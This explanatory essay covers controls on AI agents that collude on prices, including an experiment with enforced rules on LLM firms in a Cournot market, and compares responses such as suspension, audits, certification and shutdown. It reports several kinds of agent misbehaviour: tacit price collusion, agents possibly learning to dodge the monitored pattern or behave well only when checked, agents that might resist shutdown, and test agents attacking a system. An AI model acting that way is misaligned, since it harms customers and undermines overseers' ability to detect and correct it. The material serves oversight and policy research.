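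An agent has no business to lose, but penalties can still influence it if they are part of its training or instructions. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers changed the learning formula of simple pricing programs to penalise prices above the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. An authority could not achieve this by threatening a penalty from outside, because the method requires access to the program to retrain it.

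Announcing surveillance had only a weak effect on language models. In the position paper *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, agents that were told their behaviour would be monitored captured 28% of the available extra profit, compared with 44% without the warning, though the margins of error overlap. Telling agents only that their thoughts would be monitored made no difference. Since agents might also resist a shutdown, it is safer to direct the threat at the operator, who cannot escape it by restarting the agent under a new name.

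### An experiment with enforced rules

*Institutional AI* tested whether penalties work better than instructions. The researchers simulated a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total supply determines the price. Two firms, each run by a language model, could both make the same two products. The agents could not message each other, but they could collude by dividing the market so that each firm dominated one product.

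The researchers used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in six pairings. They ran the market 90 times each without rules, with a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and with enforced rules. They graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than theory predicts for competing firms.

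Under the enforced rules, an ordinary computer program checked the firms' output and market shares in every round, and another applied penalties from a published list. A firm first received a warning. It could then lose 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and a persistent offender could be excluded from the market for several rounds. Firms that returned to competitive behaviour could regain good standing.

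| Rules | Average severity | Severe runs | Strong or severe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 50% | 71% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44% | 69% |
| Enforced rules | 1.8 | 5.6% | 24% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini's average severity rose from 2.9 to 3.6. Enforcement reduced average severity in all six pairings, but mostly by correcting the agents after they had started to collude, since 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended firms only 12 times. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough.

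The simulation made enforcement unusually easy. The monitoring program had exact data on every firm's output and could confiscate a firm's profit immediately, whereas a real authority would have to obtain the data and defend the fine in court. The market had no contracts, messages between firms or new competitors. The program checked for the same specialisation and dominance that the researchers used to grade the runs, and it sent firms notices instructing them to diversify. The agents may have learned to avoid that pattern without competing harder in other ways. Total profits fell by 16%, but that figure includes the fines, so it doesn't establish how much customers gained.

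Fines worked much less well in the certification paper's price game. A language model acting as a "warden" set the fines, and the agents still captured 39% of the extra profit, compared with 44% without the warden. The size of the fines may explain much of the difference. They were generally a few percent of profits, while collusion had raised the agents' profits by about 23%, so colluding was still profitable. Written bans may not always fail either, since GPT-5.4 had better results in the same paper.

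### Milder measures

Idowu and colleagues sort the methods people use against cartels into five groups: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. They suggest a version of each for AI agents. Shutdown by a human operator is one of several governance measures they list. The taxonomy is useful, but they did not test how well the measures work.

Sanctions can be gradual. A marketplace could first limit an agent to less valuable customers or transactions, then suspend it for a fixed time, and ban it only after repeated violations. It could also remove whatever makes the collusion possible, such as a message channel or shared memory. Automatic suspension works well for a trading or pricing agent because there is an obvious fallback: the exchange cancels the agent's open orders, or the shop goes back to prices set by a person. Since a mistaken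 suspension would do little harm, the marketplace can act on fairly weak evidence, though it should first check whether a rise in everyone's costs explains the agents' behavior.

Markets can be designed to make collusion harder. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others, who find out too late to respond. In 2016, the European Commission persuaded container shipping companies to stop announcing price rises that they were not bound to carry out, because the announcements could help them coordinate. Agents could receive information about their rivals late or only as averages, so that they would take longer to retaliate against a price cut. This works in auctions and procurement but is hard to apply to online shops, where a rival's agent can read the same prices as any customer.

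Leniency could be built into the market as well. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Banerjee to guarantee the revenue of the first agent to cut its price if the others then punished it. The guarantee would remove the fear of punishment that keeps prices high, and if it worked perfectly, nobody would have to pay it. However, agents might learn to take turns colluding and claiming the reward. Leniency has a better record with firms run by people. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel.

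Random audits cost little and make it harder for agents to behave well only when they expect a check. An audit can raise p enough to justify a narrow order, or lower it enough to leave an innocent firm alone, but it does not stop harm by itself.

### Certification before agents enter a market

The certification paper proposes requiring reasoning agents to pass behavioural tests before they make decisions that affect markets. It argues mainly that penalties after the fact depend on detecting a violation, and these agents can keep prices high without leaving evidence of an agreement. Critics answer that certification would be premature and burdensome while models change so quickly, and that monitoring should be enough.

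Certification imposes a cost on every agent, including harmless ones. Suppose that 1% of groups would collude, certification would prevent 60% of the damage they do, and testing a group costs $5,000. Testing is then worthwhile if the average colluding group would otherwise do more than about $830,000 of damage. That is plausible for petrol stations in a large city or for airlines, but less so for small shops with many competitors.

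The test has to measure prices as well as profits. The small DeepSeek-R1 agents that priced badly when told not to collude could pass a test based on profits alone, even though their customers paid almost as much as a cartel would charge. The paper therefore recommends that certified agents reach roughly competitive prices for sensible reasons.

A narrow certificate might cover one product, region and set of instructions, while a broad one would cover a model in many uses. Broad certificates would be cheaper, but an agent might behave differently in a market the test did not include. The adjustment described earlier to the model's internal numbers lowered prices to $1.494, near the competitive price, and also worked at other price levels and in another model family. But a certificate would offer little assurance if the operator could easily reverse the adjustment.

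### Which measures suit which case

Reid and colleagues point out that the available controls depend on who governs the agents. One organisation may control all of them, several may share a set of rules, or nobody may be in charge, as on the open internet. Price collusion usually involves several firms, so a marketplace or regulator has to impose the controls. OpenAI controlled every agent in the attack on Hugging Face, so it could have used any control.

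| Measure | Colluding on prices | Attacking a system |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension | Suitable where a person can set prices instead | Suitable if the trigger is a forbidden action, such as leaving the test network |
| Limits on speed or abilities | Removing message channels helps; limiting requests usually does little | Can slow the attack while staff investigate |
| Separating agents | Works best in auctions and procurement | Valuable in advance, but agents may find a way around it |
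| Certification | Suitable for markets with few sellers | Too late if the attack happens during testing |
| Leniency | Useful when people know about the collusion | Can encourage early reports, but won't stop an active attack |
| Audits | Suitable, because there is usually time to investigate | Useful for finding the cause and preventing another attack |
| Shutdown | Rarely worth it beyond the agents involved | Often worth it for the runs involved, and more widely if the attack is spreading |

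For price collusion, an authority usually has time to collect more evidence and start with the narrowest measure. Customers keep overpaying in the meantime, but a court can order compensation later. A shop can also keep selling coffee machines while a person sets the price.

Agents breaking into a system call for a faster response, because stolen data cannot be taken back and each new password may open another system. The response should first cut their network access and cancel their credentials, then stop the runs and preserve the records. When the agents belong to an internal test, as OpenAI's did, no customer depends on them and C may be little more than a few days of lost research. If a pause costs $100,000, e is 0.6 and the agents could do $10 million of damage, the pause is worth ordering once p exceeds about 1.7%.
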